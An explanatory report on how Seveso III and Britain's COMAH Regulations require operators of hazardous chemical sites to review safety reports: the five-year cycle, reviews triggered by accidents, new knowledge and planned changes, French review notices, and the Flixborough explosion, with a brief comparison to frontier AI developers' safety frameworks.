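# The Seveso III safety report review: the five-year cycle, reviews triggered by changes and accidents, and their fit with frontier AI safety plans

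## What a safety report is and when it must be reviewed

European law requires the operators of the most hazardous chemical sites to write a safety report showing a public authority that they know what could go badly wrong on the site and have done what is necessary to prevent it. The Lubrizol plant in Rouen, in northern France, is one of these sites. It makes and stores phosphorus and sulphur compounds for lubricants. Its operator has to describe the plant and its surroundings, list the dangerous substances on site, and describe the accidents that could happen, including how likely they are or what conditions would cause them. It also has to explain which equipment and procedures would prevent those accidents. The report has to stay correct for as long as the plant runs, so the law also sets out when operators must review it.

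The duty comes from *Directive 2012/18/EU of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2012), known as Seveso III. In Great Britain, the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations 2015 (COMAH) implemented the Directive, except for its land-use planning rules, which are in planning legislation. Ireland's regulations are also called COMAH.

### Sites, tiers and operators

The duties apply to an *establishment*, which Article 3 of the same Directive defines as the whole location under one operator's control where dangerous substances are present, including shared infrastructure. An *installation* is a technical unit within the establishment, including equipment and structures such as its pipework, machinery, private railway sidings and docks. The difference matters for reviews because a planned change often concerns a single installation, while the safety report covers the entire establishment.

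Establishments come in two tiers, and quantity alone decides between them. An annex to the Directive sets two thresholds for each dangerous substance or class of substances. A site that reaches the lower threshold but not the higher one is lower-tier. A site that reaches the higher one is upper-tier and owes a safety report. A site can also be upper-tier when no single substance reaches its threshold, because the operator has to add together substances that pose the same kind of hazard. With q for the quantity on site and Q for the upper-tier threshold, the site qualifies if

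q₁/Q₁ + q₂/Q₂ + … ≥ 1

A depot with 60% of the threshold quantity of one flammable liquid and 50% of another therefore scores 1.1 and is upper-tier. The total includes substances the operator expects to hold and those that could foreseeably form if a process ran out of control.

The European Commission's *Report from the Commission to the European Parliament and the Council* (2025) put the number of establishments in the EU at 11,059 in 2022. About 43% were upper-tier, so roughly 4,750 sites had a safety report to keep under review. About a third of all establishments are in Germany. The largest category is power generation, supply and distribution, at 15%, followed by fuel storage at 11%. The European Commission's *Seveso III Implementation Report* (2025) also mentions food manufacturers and agriculture, so many establishments are not what most people would call chemical works.

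The *operator* is the person or company that runs or controls the establishment or installation. National law may also place the operator's duties on whoever has decisive economic or technical power over how it functions. The *competent authority* is the public body that examines safety reports, inspects establishments and can prohibit their operation. In Britain, the Health and Safety Executive (HSE), the national regulator for workplace safety, fills this role jointly with the environment agency for England, Scotland or Wales. The Office for Nuclear Regulation takes HSE's place at nuclear sites.

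### What the operator must demonstrate

The safety report builds on a written policy and a management system. The *major-accident prevention policy* (MAPP) states the operator's aims and principles for preventing major accidents. According to HSE's *Background for operators*, it will usually be short and simple, with the detail left to operating procedures, training records, job descriptions and audit reports. The *safety management system* is how the operator carries out the policy. It covers staff responsibilities, hazard identification, control of changes to the plant, emergency planning and audits. Lower-tier operators also need a MAPP, and upper-tier operators must include theirs in the safety report as a separate document.

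Article 10(1) of the Directive gives the safety report five purposes:

- to demonstrate that the operator has put a MAPP, and a safety management system for implementing it, into effect;
- to demonstrate that the operator has identified the major-accident hazards and the possible accident scenarios, and has taken the necessary measures to prevent such accidents and limit their consequences for people and the environment;
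- to demonstrate that the design, construction, operation and maintenance of everything on site with a bearing on major-accident hazards are adequately safe and reliable;
- to demonstrate that internal emergency plans exist, and to supply the information that outside bodies need for the external emergency plan;
- to give the authority enough information to decide where new activities or developments may go around existing establishments.

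Most of these purposes require the operator to demonstrate something, not just describe the site. An operator can have an accurate drawing of every pipe and still have a report that no longer demonstrates what it must, for example because newer research shows that a vapour cloud could travel further than the old calculation allowed. The last purpose, and part of the one before it, concern decisions that other people make. A planner deciding on a housing estate near the fence and a local authority working out whom to evacuate both rely on the operator's scenarios, so an out-of-date report misleads them too.

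The Directive defines a *major accident* as an occurrence, such as a major emission, fire or explosion, that results from uncontrolled developments while an establishment is operating. It must involve at least one dangerous substance and lead to serious danger to human health or the environment, whether immediate or delayed, inside or outside the establishment. The definition doesn't require deaths. The fire at the Lubrizol plant in September 2019 killed no one, but it produced a large smoke plume and the authorities imposed a 500-metre exclusion zone.

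### The review rule

Article 10(5) contains the fixed interval and two kinds of triggering event. The operator must review the safety report, and "where necessary" update it:

- at least every five years;
- after a major accident at its own establishment;
- at any other time, on its own initiative or at the authority's request, where new facts justify it, or new technical knowledge about safety, or better methods of assessing hazards.

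Operators must review their safety reports at least every five years. Operators of existing upper-tier sites had until 1 June 2016 to submit a report under the new Directive, unless an earlier report already complied and nothing in it had changed. An operator that submitted on that date and always waited the full five years would have reviews due by June 2021 and June 2026.

The accident trigger requires a review only after an accident at the operator's own establishment. An explosion at a competitor's plant does not by itself oblige other operators to review their reports. It can lead to a review through the knowledge trigger, which expressly includes what people learn from analysing accidents and, "as far as possible", near misses. The operator or the authority must then judge whether the lesson justifies a review.

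Major accidents are also rare. The European Commission counted 62 in the published records for 2019 to 2022, or about 15 a year across some 11,000 establishments. The true figure is probably somewhat higher, because reports can take up to two years to appear. Even so, most operators will go from one five-year review to the next without having a major accident, and if only accidents triggered reviews, most safety reports would go unreviewed for decades.

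Article 11 covers planned changes. It applies when an operator intends to modify an installation, a storage facility, a process or the establishment itself, or to change the nature, physical form or quantity of its dangerous substances. The change must be one that could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards or move the establishment between tiers in either direction. A site that reduces its stocks enough to become lower-tier is therefore covered. The Directive does not define "significant", and national authorities have had to develop tests for it.

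Article 11 also requires the operator to review more than the safety report, including the MAPP, the safety management system and the *notification*, the authority's basic record of who runs the site and what is on it. A new process may require different training or a different chain of responsibility even if it changes none of the accident scenarios.

### Two points that are easy to get wrong

Under Article 11, an operator planning a modification must review the documents, update them where necessary and inform the authority of the details "in advance of that modification". Summaries sometimes make this timing less clear. HSE tells operators in its general introduction to COMAH that after a modification or new information the report must be reviewed and if necessary revised "at the time", which a reader could take to mean that the review may happen during the building work. The order matters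 because a review can find that the change needs another safeguard, and altering a tank costs far less at the design stage than once it is full of petrol.

Article 11 requires the operator to inform the authority but contains no general duty to wait for an answer. Article 10(6) requires the authority to send the operator its conclusions on a safety report within a reasonable period, but its list of cases where this applies does not explicitly mention updates under Article 11. The check is stronger if a modification changes the stock of dangerous substances enough to turn a lower-tier site into an upper-tier one. The Directive then treats the site as a new establishment, and the operator must send in a safety report a reasonable time beforehand.

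Review, revision and resubmission are separate steps, though they are often treated as one. A review checks whether the report is still correct and sufficient, and may end with no change. If the review shows that a change is needed, the operator revises the text, which the Directive calls an update. Under Article 10(5), the operator must then send either the whole updated report or only the updated parts "without delay".

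Suppose a fuel depot's operator wants to add a storage tank. Before building it, the operator checks the whole safety report against the proposed change. The inventory, two fire scenarios and a page of the emergency plan may need rewriting, while the descriptions of the river and the maintenance system remain accurate. The operator sends the authority the rewritten parts. Five years later, it reviews the report again. If nothing needs changing, the review still fulfils the operator's duty under the Directive.

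That last case is a practical problem because the Directive requires operators to send updates, and an authority that receives none cannot tell whether the operator reviewed the report carefully and found nothing to change or did not review it at all. In Britain, HSE avoids this by requiring the operator to notify the authority even when the five-year review leads to no revision. A questionnaire for member states on how they apply the Directive, reproduced by the German legal-monitoring service Lexaris, blurs the difference between reviewing and updating. It includes a question on whether all the safety reports that needed it have been "updated in the course of the previous five years". It is unclear how a country should count a report that passed its review unchanged, and a country could get a good score by counting new documents, however well or badly the reports were checked.

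### From Seveso to Seveso III

The Directive is named after the Italian town of Seveso. On 10 July 1976, a runaway reaction at the ICMESA chemical plant in neighbouring Meda, north of Milan, released a cloud containing TCDD, a highly toxic and persistent dioxin, which fell most heavily on Seveso. The plant made trichlorophenol, used in herbicides and fungicides. The dioxin formed when control of the reaction was lost, and the Directive's present definition of "presence" includes substances that form in this way. Magenta (2026), in *Seveso, 50 years on*, lists increased production rates, a change in how the plant ran, and poor management of procedures among the contributing causes. The European Community responded in 1982 with Directive 82/501/EEC, the first Seveso Directive. Directive 96/82/EC, or Seveso II, replaced it in 1996. The European Parliament's *Control of major-accident hazards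 involving dangerous substances* (2012) describes the negotiations over Seveso III between the Council, the Parliament and the Commission as extensive and intensive. Seveso III followed on 4 July 2012, and member states had to apply it from 1 June 2015.

### The rule in 2025 and 2026

Neither the EU nor Britain appears to have changed, or proposed changing, the review rule in 2025 or 2026. In its September 2025 report, the European Commission planned to improve compliance, simplify reporting, share more lessons between countries and prepare for climate change and the energy transition, but it did not list an amendment of the Directive. The simplification began in January 2025 with a new format for the reports that governments send to the Commission, and it does not change operators' duties. For the fiftieth anniversary of the Seveso accident, the Commission promised to keep the framework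 "fit for purpose", according to The Brussels Times' *Seveso disaster’s legacy persists as EU vows tougher safety rules*, but named no specific change.

A change is most likely to come from the Commission's environmental omnibus of December 2025, a package meant to cut administrative burdens. According to the European Parliament, the part on industrial emissions would let governments exempt some operators from reporting on waste transfers, production volumes and operating hours. These reporting duties are separate from the safety report, but the package is broad and still before Parliament.

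Meanwhile, the Commission is enforcing the Directive as it stands. In November 2026 it decided to take Poland to the EU's Court of Justice, partly because of faults in Polish rules on what safety reports must contain and on public access to them (CDE Almería, *La Comisión remite a Polonia al TJUE por incumplir la Directiva Seveso*, 2026). The Commission had opened the case in June 2021 and Poland had promised to amend its law, so a country can fall short on the basic content of safety reports for years before the case reaches court.

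In February, HSE's *The law for chemicals regulation is changing* (2026) announced amendments to Britain's regimes for biocides, the classification and labelling of chemicals, and trade in hazardous chemicals, but not to COMAH. The new regulations also include consequential amendments, and some cross-references may change because COMAH uses the classification rules to determine which substances it covers. HSE's earlier *Consultation on proposed minor administrative changes* (2021) did propose amending COMAH itself, to deal with the abolition of a public health body.

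### Frontier AI safety plans

Companies that build frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models of the day, also write documents about severe risks from their products. A *safety framework* describes how a developer assesses and limits such risks across all its models, while a *model report* covers the risks and safeguards of one model. Like a safety report, either can go out of date when the developer changes the system, something goes wrong, or researchers learn something new. Seveso III is a useful comparison because it sets out when the operators of thousands of sites must review the safety reports they submit to a public authority. The match is loose, however, because a safety report contains both the general policy and the case for one particular site, while AI developers put these in separate documents. A review trigger borrowed from Seveso III would therefore need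 to specify which document it applies to. Chemical plants also tend to last for decades, and a five-year interval that suits them may be far too long for a model that its developer replaces within a year.

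## Carrying out the five-year review

In Great Britain, regulation 10 of COMAH sets the deadline for the five-year review. The operator must review the safety report, and revise it where necessary, no later than five years after it last sent the report to the competent authority. If it did not have to send the report, because a review led to no revision and there was no new text to send, the five years run from that review. The deadline applies to any revision as well as the review, so an operator that starts its review on the fifth anniversary will probably miss it.

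### Working out the deadline

Suppose the operator of a fuel depot sends its complete safety report to the authority on 1 March 2021, so it must finish its next review by 1 March 2026. If it finishes on 12 January 2026 and finds nothing to revise, the following review is due by 12 January 2031. Finishing seven weeks early brings the next deadline forward by the same amount, which gives operators a small reason to wait until the deadline.

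The deadline is harder to calculate when the operator sends only part of the report. Suppose the depot is to get a new tank in May 2023, and before building it the operator reviews and rewrites three chapters and sends only those to the authority. Under regulation 10(1), the five years run from the date on which the operator last sent the safety report, while regulation 10(4) mentions "revised parts of a report" separately. Read literally, sending three chapters does not restart the five-year period. But this reading does not work for the five-year review itself. An operator that checked the whole report in February 2026 and sent only the few pages that needed changing would still face the old deadline of 1 March 2026, and would have to start another review at once.

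In *COMAH Competent Authority Strategy for COMAH Regulation 8* (2004), Tim Beals, a principal inspector at HSE, gave a more workable rule. The paper explained how the authority meant to handle reviews under the 1999 version of COMAH. Operators could carry out a full review at any time within the five years. A review prompted by a change also counted as a full review, and restarted the five years, if the operator had checked the whole report, however much of it the operator sent. Under this rule, the depot's deadline stays at 1 March 2026 if the operator checked only the three chapters, and moves to May 2028 if it checked the whole report.

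The 2015 Regulations have since replaced the 1999 ones, and HSE's *A guide to the Control of Major Accident Hazards Regulations (COMAH) 2015* (2015), known as L111, explains the current rules. HSE's summary of the new and changed duties in the guide includes transitional arrangements for safety reports but no change to how the five-year period restarts. Beals's rule probably still holds, though this evidence is weak because the summary is not exhaustive. An operator that wants to be certain can keep to the earlier date.

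The French rule is more explicit. Ministère de l'Environnement, de l'Énergie et de la Mer's *Avis du 8 février 2017 relatif au réexamen quinquennal* (2017), the environment ministry's guidance on the five-year review, has three possible starting dates:

- the date of the latest version of the safety report;
- the date of the latest revision or update that followed a five-year review;
- if the operator had nothing to revise or update, the date on which the prefect, the state's local representative, received its latest review document.

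In each case, the five-year period starts when the last significant supplement arrives. If an operator sends its report in January and answers the inspectors' questions with substantial new material in November, the period starts in November. This is fair to an operator that has just reworked its report, but a long exchange with the inspectors postpones the next review.

Some large French sites have a safety report in several parts that date from different years. Each part then has its own five-year cycle, although the operator can use a review to combine parts on a timetable it discusses with the inspectorate. Regulation 8 of Britain's 1999 Regulations had a similar rule for operators that sent their reports in parts. Reviewing parts at different times spreads the work out, but it makes it easier to miss a problem that involves two parts of the site, such as a fire in one unit that could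 spread to tanks in another.

### Confirming a review that changed nothing

In Britain, when a review changes nothing, regulation 10(6) requires the operator to report this to the authority in writing without delay. In 1999 the duty applied only to the five-year review, and operators only had to "inform" the authority. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 2005* (2005) changed "inform" to "notify", which normally meant in writing and could mean by email. The amendment also added these confirmations to the public register, so a neighbour of the site could find out that the operator had reviewed its report.

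The current duty covers every review under regulation 10, including one that follows an accident or precedes a modification. The authority should therefore now hear about a review prompted by a change even if the operator decides that the report can stay as it is. In 2004, Beals pointed out that the authority would not necessarily hear about such a review.

Regulation 10(6) does not specify what the confirmation must contain, so a single sentence would seem to be enough. However, an authority that receives only one sentence knows that the operator claims to have reviewed the report, but not how carefully. Beals suggested that operators also describe what prompted the review, how they decided it was needed and how they carried it out, and that they justify their conclusions. For a five-year review, he suggested that they also describe any changes since the last full review that were too small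 to prompt a review of their own, and report progress on any improvements promised after earlier assessments. These were suggestions, since COMAH did not prescribe a format.

### The French review notice

Upper-tier operators in France must document their five-year review even when they change nothing. Until 2017, they only had to revise the safety report every five years. The ministry's guidance replaced this with a *review notice* (*notice de réexamen*), a separate document in which the operator records what it checked and whether the safety report needs to change. The review is meant to make sure that the site is still compatible with its surroundings and to find possible improvements in how the operator controls its risks. The ministry specified that it is not meant to completely rebuild the existing report.

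The operator has to go through eleven points. Tillier, Bolvin and Vallée (2022), in *The Periodical Review of Safety Report in France for Upper-tier Seveso Establishments*, explain what each involves. All three work at Ineris, the French national institute for industrial environment and risks, which publishes methods that operators and inspectors use for safety reports. In outline, the points are:

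1. Changes in professional good practice. Trade associations such as France Chimie publish technical guides, for example on flood risks.
2. New technology for safety measures, such as a sensor that responds faster or lasts longer in acid conditions.
3. Scientific and technical developments concerning the substances and the accidents they can cause, including toxic thresholds and the models that predict how far the effects would reach.
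4. New national regulations, and new orders from the prefect that apply only to this site.
5. Failings that inspectors or the operator's own checks have found, and how well the operator's response worked.
6. The results of inspections for ageing equipment under a national modernisation plan.
7. Modifications since the last revision that affect the accident scenarios in the safety report.
8. Failures of safety measures, and accidents, incidents and near misses at the site, in the same company or group, and elsewhere in the industry.
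9. Lessons from emergency exercises. Sites must test their internal emergency plans at least once a year, and the authorities test the external plans every three years.
10. Changes around the site, such as new housing, or a new factory where an accident could spread to the site.
11. The risk analysis, in the light of everything above.

Tillier and colleagues consider new safety technology and modifications to the site among the most important points. Safety equipment can improve a lot in five years, and since the Rouen fire France has also required operators to rank the possible new measures. The operator also has to consider the combined effect of modifications, because several minor ones could together make an accident more likely or more serious. A major modification has its own procedure and may already have led to a new safety report, but for a minor one the operator only has to inform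 the authority.

For each safety measure, the operator compares the number of failures with the number of times the equipment was tested or needed. A shut-off valve that fails twice in ten attempts to close is much less reliable than one that fails twice in a thousand. If the operator assumed in the safety report that the valve was very reliable and it failed twice in ten attempts, the report's estimate of the probability of the accident it was meant to prevent is also too low.

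The operator can get much of the information it needs on inspections, ageing equipment, modifications, failures and exercises from its existing audits and management reviews of the safety management system.

The ministry also limited what counts as a scientific development. A recognised and documented advance is a reason to revise the safety report if it significantly changes the hazard, for example by showing that a substance is more toxic than researchers thought or that existing models greatly underestimate how far an explosion's effects reach. A more refined version of modelling software is not necessarily a reason to revise the report. Without this limit, an operator might have to recalculate hundreds of distances after each software update. If new modelling is needed, the operator must show how the danger distances vary with height, up to about 30 metres above the ground in most places,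 because a toxic cloud that passes over houses can still reach the upper floors of a block of flats.

The regional environmental inspectorate for Provence, DREAL Provence-Alpes-Côte d'Azur (2021), described the method as "management by differences", in which the operator concentrates on what has changed since the reference study. To make this easier, the ministry requires operators to keep the same names and numbers for accident scenarios across versions and to explain any changes in the assumptions behind their calculations. An inspector can then compare the same scenario in the old and new reports.

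The weakness of this method is that it assumes the reference study was right. The ministry did expect a review to lead to action if the operator found errors in the earlier work, but someone looking for changes since 2021 is not very likely to notice a hazard that the 2021 study missed.

### Three questions and one possible "no"

After working through the eleven points, the operator has to answer three questions:

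- Are the safety measures still appropriate? The existing ones must be sufficient, effective, reliable and durable. The operator must also consider new ones whose cost would not be disproportionate to their benefits.
- Are the conclusions of the safety report still valid?
- Is the site still compatible with its surroundings, given the operator's safety measures and what the public authorities have done, such as restricting building nearby or preparing an emergency plan?

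If the answer to any question is "no", the operator must revise the safety report. The revision can be complete or partial, depending on which installations the problem affects. If the site may no longer be compatible with its surroundings, or the hazards differ from those in the earlier report, the operator must also consider further safety measures and, where appropriate, a timetable for introducing them.

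The answer can become "no" even if nothing on the site has changed. French safety reports place each possible major accident on a grid according to its probability and the number of people it could affect. In one area of the grid the risk is acceptable, and in another it is unacceptable, so the operator must add safety measures. In between, the operator must make the risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP), which means reducing it until the cost of any further reduction would be disproportionate to the benefit. Suppose a developer builds flats within range of a possible tank fire. The fire is no more likely than before, but it could now affect many more people, so it may move from the acceptable area into one where the operator has to act.

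If all three answers are "yes", the operator can leave the safety report unchanged and send the prefect only the review notice. Alternatively, it can make minor corrections, such as fixing drawings and equipment descriptions that small modifications have made inaccurate. The French rules call these corrections an "update", a narrower meaning than the Directive gives the word, and reserve "revision" for cases where any answer is "no". A French operator that revises or updates the report must also consider changes to its internal emergency plan, MAPP and safety management system, and present them in the review notice.

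The operator answers these questions itself, and if it answers "no", it must rewrite all or part of a report that may run to hundreds of pages. The authorities then examine the new version and may impose new requirements on the site. According to slides on ecologie.gouv.fr (2019), the ministry's website, an operator uses the safety report to show the prefect that the site can have its permit, and the prefect also relies on it when setting minimum performance targets. An operator therefore has reason to answer "yes" in a borderline case.

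Several checks limit this. The review notice must cover all eleven points, so an operator that wants to hide a problem must either leave something out or argue that it doesn't matter. The inspectorate examines the notice and may visit the site to check it. The authority can also order a revision at any time, in particular if it disagrees with the operator's conclusions. How well these checks work depends on how much time the inspectors have, and someone who only reads a well-written notice could still miss that the plant is badly maintained.

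### Was the old automatic revision better?

Tillier and colleagues consider the review notice an improvement in scope over the automatic revision it replaced. A French safety report does not normally discuss the site's inspection history or emergency exercises, so an operator could have rewritten its report every five years without asking why inspectors kept finding the same fault, or why the alarm had not worked in the last exercise. The notice requires the operator to review these matters and consider what they mean for the accident scenarios.

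The effect on workload depends on whether the safety report needs revising. A review notice is a few dozen pages long, while a full safety report has a few hundred. If little has changed, the operator saves time, which is valuable because safety departments are often overloaded, and the authority has less to read. France had 725 upper-tier establishments in 2020, so on average about 145 would reach their five-year review each year, and the national saving could be large. But if the operator has to revise the report, it must write both documents, which takes longer than the old procedure did. The authority may lose little time, since the notice explains what has changed in the report.

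These judgements come from specialists who know the system well, but Tillier and colleagues give no measurements of the hours saved or of how often a review notice leads to a revision. If most operators still had to revise their reports, the new procedure would have added work overall.

Ineris also has two criticisms of the five-year review, which apply to both the automatic revision and the notice. French law does not explicitly require operators to update the *risk analysis*, in which a group works through each possible accident in detail, including its causes and the measures meant to stop it. Many operators use a *bow-tie diagram* for this, with the accident in the middle, its causes on the left, its consequences on the right and the safety measures along the lines between them. The last of the eleven points only requires operators to consider whether they need a new risk analysis. Ineris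 recommends updating the analysis at every five-year review, and preferably after each change to the site. This takes a lot of time, but it teaches the participants what could happen and why each safety measure matters, which reading a summary would not.

The other criticism is that a safety report can become a purely administrative document, which the operator writes for the authority and then puts away. Ineris thinks operators should use it in their daily work, for example when they monitor safety equipment, prepare for inspections or plan for emergencies. People who use the report regularly are likely to notice errors that could otherwise remain until the next review or even longer.

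### The British idea of a backstop

Beals called the five-year review in Britain a "back-stop". The authority wanted operators to review the relevant parts of their safety reports whenever something important changed. The five-year review would catch what those reviews had missed, especially minor changes that had not justified a review at the time but might be significant together.

The 2005 amendment reflected this idea in the order of the duties. The original regulation began with the five-year review. *The Control of Major Accident Hazards (Amendment) Regulations 2005* moved it to the end, after the reviews prompted by changes to the safety management system and by new facts, and added that it had to be done "fully". The new order was a signal to operators and did not remove any duty. The current Regulations put the five-year deadline first again, so readers today could easily think the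 five-year review is the most important one.

*COMAH- The waiting game* (Stoker, 2009) illustrates how small changes can combine. Caroline Stoker, who worked for a safety consultancy, described a large terminal where a valve on the pipe feeding a storage tank had failed. The operator replaced it with one that looked equivalent, but the old valve closed if it lost its supply of compressed air and the new one opened. The valve was part of an automatic system that stopped the tank from overfilling, so a loss of air could now let the flow continue instead of stopping it.

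Around the same time, an experienced employee retired and the operator hired a new maintenance team. The employee's replacement might not know that the valve was part of the overfill protection, and the new team might fit the same type of valve on other tanks. Each change seems ordinary and might not attract the attention a major project would. But the safety report would still rely on overfill protection that was no longer as good as the operator had claimed.

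The example also shows that the five-year review can fail as a backstop. In principle, the valve alone should have prompted a review, because it weakened a measure that the operator relied on to prevent a major accident. If nobody recognised this when the valve was fitted, the same people might miss it at the five-year review too. Someone who only rereads the safety report will find a convincing description of a valve that closes when the air fails. To discover the problem, a reviewer has to compare the report with the valve on the pipe, or at least with the maintenance records.

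How thorough the five-year review needs to be therefore depends on what the operator has done since the last one. Beals expected it to be "relatively light-touch" for operators that had already reviewed their reports after each important change. They would check the whole report, but only enough to confirm that it still met its legal purposes and contained the required information. He acknowledged that operators that had done few reviews after changes, as seemed to be common at the time, would have more work to do. Ineris recommends redoing the risk analysis every five years, which is much more demanding. This is also safer for an operator that is unsure whether its records of past changes are complete, because a light review will not find changes that nobody wrote down.

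### The surge expected in 2005

Beals reported in 2004 that many British operators mistakenly believed they had to resubmit their entire safety report every five years. Operators could have wasted effort rewriting chapters that were still correct, and inspectors could have wasted effort rereading them.

It was particularly worrying because many reviews were about to fall due together, in what Beals called a "hump". Operators whose reports were due for an update under the previous rules between April 1999 and early February 2000 could wait until 3 February 2000 to send their first COMAH report. Their five-year reviews were therefore due by February 2005, and those of a larger group a year later.

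A fixed interval tends to repeat such surges, because operators that submit reports on the same date and wait the full five years will share the same deadline every time. An operator can break the pattern by reviewing its whole report early. Reviewing only the parts affected by a change makes the next five-year review easier but does not move its date. The authority hoped that more of these partial reviews would reduce the work in 2005 and prevent similar surges later. It also told operators to start planning at once and to make sure they could reliably record modifications, new knowledge and changes to their safety management systems.

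Stoker wrote in 2009 that most companies still did not look at their safety reports until the deadline approached. She did not cite a survey, and her employer worked in regulatory compliance, so her estimate calls for some caution. But it suggests that the change of emphasis in 2005 had not altered most operators' habits. She recommended a review every one or two years.

The five-year interval came to Britain with the 1999 Regulations, which implemented Seveso II. Britain's earlier rules, the Control of Industrial Major Accident Hazards Regulations 1984, had already required operators to update their reports periodically. Beals does not explain why the interval became five years, and *Review of safety reports* gives no reason for the figure, so neither source supports treating five years as an estimate of how quickly a safety report goes out of date. The backstop idea suggests a more modest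 justification, which is that five years may be acceptable if operators deal with important changes as they happen. The interval is much harder to defend if they do not.

### The "living safety report"

In the longer term, the British authority wanted operators to keep a *living safety report*, revised whenever something changed instead of at the next periodic review. According to Beals, the term became common after Lord Cullen's rail safety inquiries, which followed the 1999 Ladbroke Grove train crash in London. Beals thought that few chemical operators had made the safety report a real part of their management systems, and that many saw it as a legal hurdle. Ineris made much the same complaint about administrative documents in France 18 years later.

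Beals's solution was to add one decision to the risk assessment that operators should already carry out before changing a plant. The operator should also consider whether the change affects a major-accident hazard and, if so, whether the safety report needs a review. An engineer who wants to replace a valve, for example, would have to answer these questions before the work could go ahead, while the people involved still remember what the old valve did.

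COMAH did not require operators to maintain their safety reports continuously. Beals warned that if they tried to, and every small alteration led to new paperwork, they could spend a great deal of effort on the report without making the site any safer. He wanted the authority and industry to agree on what a report had to demonstrate and include only that. A shorter report is easier to keep correct. For example, if it states what each pump must do and what happens if the pump stops, but not the make and model, the operator can buy a different pump without amending the report unless the function or the consequences change.

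## Deciding whether a planned change requires a review

On 1 June 1974 an explosion destroyed most of the Nypro chemical works at Flixborough, in the east of England. It killed 28 people on site, injured another 36, and damaged 1,821 houses and 167 shops and factories. *The Flixborough disaster* (Department of Employment, 1975), the report of the official inquiry, concluded that the cause was a temporary pipe. The company had installed it two months earlier in place of a cracked reactor, and nobody had properly assessed its design. The duty to review a safety report before a significant modification guards against changes like this one, which made a sound plant dangerous within a few days.

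### The bypass pipe at Flixborough

In the unit that exploded, cyclohexane, a liquid about as hazardous as petrol, reacted with air at 155°C and under pressure. The liquid flowed through a row of six reactors, each 14 inches lower than the one before. On 27 March 1974 staff found a leak in the fifth reactor, and the next morning they saw that the crack was about six feet long. Managers and engineers met that day and decided to remove the reactor, connect the fourth to the sixth with a pipe, and restart. The pipe was ready by the evening of 29 March.

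The openings on the two reactors were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site measured 20 inches. Because the reactors stood at different heights, the pipe also needed bends. Staff calculated that it could carry the flow and that a straight pipe could withstand the pressure. They did not calculate the forces on a bent pipe fixed between two *bellows*, the flexible joints that allow pipework to expand. The pressure pushed on the two ends along different lines, which created a turning force on the assembly and pushed the bellows sideways, a load they are not designed to withstand. At working pressure the thrust was about 38 tonnes. Nobody consulted the British Standard or the bellows manufacturer's guide, and the only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. The company tested the finished assembly for leaks at 9 kg/cm², although the plant's safety valves opened only at 11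 kg/cm².

The people at the meeting thought of the connection as a "routine plumbing job". The inquiry accepted that none of them knowingly took a risk, but found that they overlooked the difficulties because they wanted to restart production. Inspecting the other five reactors first would have kept the plant shut for several days. The inquiry believed, without being certain, that the engineers would then have recognised at least some of the problems with the pipe. A review required before a change can provide a similar pause.

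The inquiry recommended that companies design, build, test and maintain every modification to the same standards as the original plant. Companies now usually have a procedure called *management of change*, in which someone assesses and approves a change before work begins. *How Management of Change Failures Contributed to the Disaster* (Mundy, 2024) reports that few people in the industry appreciated the idea in 1974.

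Two years before the explosion, the same works had completed a much bigger change, a £15 million expansion that more than tripled its planned capacity for caprolactam, a raw material for nylon. The new plant used cyclohexane instead of phenol, and large quantities of it, hot and pressurised, now circulated close to existing offices and laboratories. Any reasonable test would treat that expansion as significant. But a test based on a project's cost or size would have missed the pipe, which took two days to make from materials that were mostly already on site.

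### Changes to the plant and its substances

Article 11 of Seveso III covers changes to the establishment, an installation, a storage facility, a process or the dangerous substances, so a new office block can count as well as a new reactor. Changes of tier always count, but any other change must be one that "could have significant consequences for major-accident hazards". The word "could" means that an operator must carry out a review if a worse accident is possible, even if it does not expect one.

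The corresponding article of *Council Directive 96/82/EC* (1996), or Seveso II, did not mention physical form or changes of tier. Physical form can greatly affect the hazard. A combustible material may be fairly easy to store as pellets, but the same quantity of fine powder can form an explosive dust cloud.

In Britain, regulation 10 of COMAH, headed *Review of safety reports*, has a shorter list. Paragraph (2)(d) covers modifications to the establishment, the process, and the nature, physical form or quantity of dangerous substances. It omits installations and storage facilities, but these are parts of an establishment, so the difference is probably small. It also omits changes of tier. A lower-tier site has no safety report to review, and a site that leaves the upper tier no longer needs one.

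### Changes to the organisation

Britain also requires a review of the safety report after a change to the safety management system that could have significant consequences for preventing major accidents or limiting their effects. This trigger, in regulation 10(2)(e), applies even if the equipment stays the same. It goes further than Article 11 of the Directive, under which an operator reviews its management system because it is changing the plant.

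The staffing at Flixborough shows why this could matter. The works engineer, a chartered mechanical engineer, left early in 1974, and the company still had not replaced him when the reactor cracked. The services engineer, whose training was mainly electrical, coordinated the department in the meantime. The general works manager and managing director were both chemical engineers. According to the Department of Employment inquiry, nobody on site had the qualifications and authority to deal with a complex mechanical problem and insist on the necessary measures. Staff could call on a senior engineer from the National Coal Board, which owned part of the company. He told the inquiry he would have wanted the other reactors inspected before a restart, but nobody asked him.

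A British operator that loses its only senior mechanical engineer and divides the work among other staff must consider whether its safety report still accurately describes who controls changes to the plant. Stoker gives other examples of organisational changes that could be significant, including replacing employees with contractors, combining two jobs, and amending the *permit-to-work* system, under which workers need written permission before they start certain dangerous tasks. Such changes can also affect just one team. In 2004 Beals noted that the official guidance concentrated on changes across the whole establishment, although management systems can change at many levels.

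An operator must review its safety report before it modifies the plant, but regulation 10(2)(e) requires a review "following" a change to the management system. This makes sense for events the operator does not plan, such as a resignation. It is harder to justify for a reorganisation prepared over months, because the operator could then discover a gap in responsibilities when the plant is already running with it. The regulation allows an earlier review, which is safer for a planned reorganisation.

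### What counts as significant

Neither the Directive nor the British Regulations define "significant". Chemical Industry Journal, a trade magazine, calls it a subjective term and suggests that operators begin by reviewing their risk assessment.

The British authority offered a general test for what the 1999 Regulations called "significant repercussions". According to Stoker, a change was significant if it altered the nature of the major-accident risks so that the operator needed different measures to keep them as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP). She advised operators to ask whether the change introduces a new major-accident hazard, alters the risk from an existing one, or affects the measures for controlling an accident, including the emergency plans for the surrounding area.

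These are sensible questions, but the test is partly circular. It is meant to establish whether a review is necessary, but an operator has to do much of the work of a review to find out whether a change requires different safety measures. Beals mentioned another possible criterion: whether the safety report would still fulfil its legal purposes after the change. He acknowledged that this was not much help, because it amounted to little more than telling operators to comply with the law.

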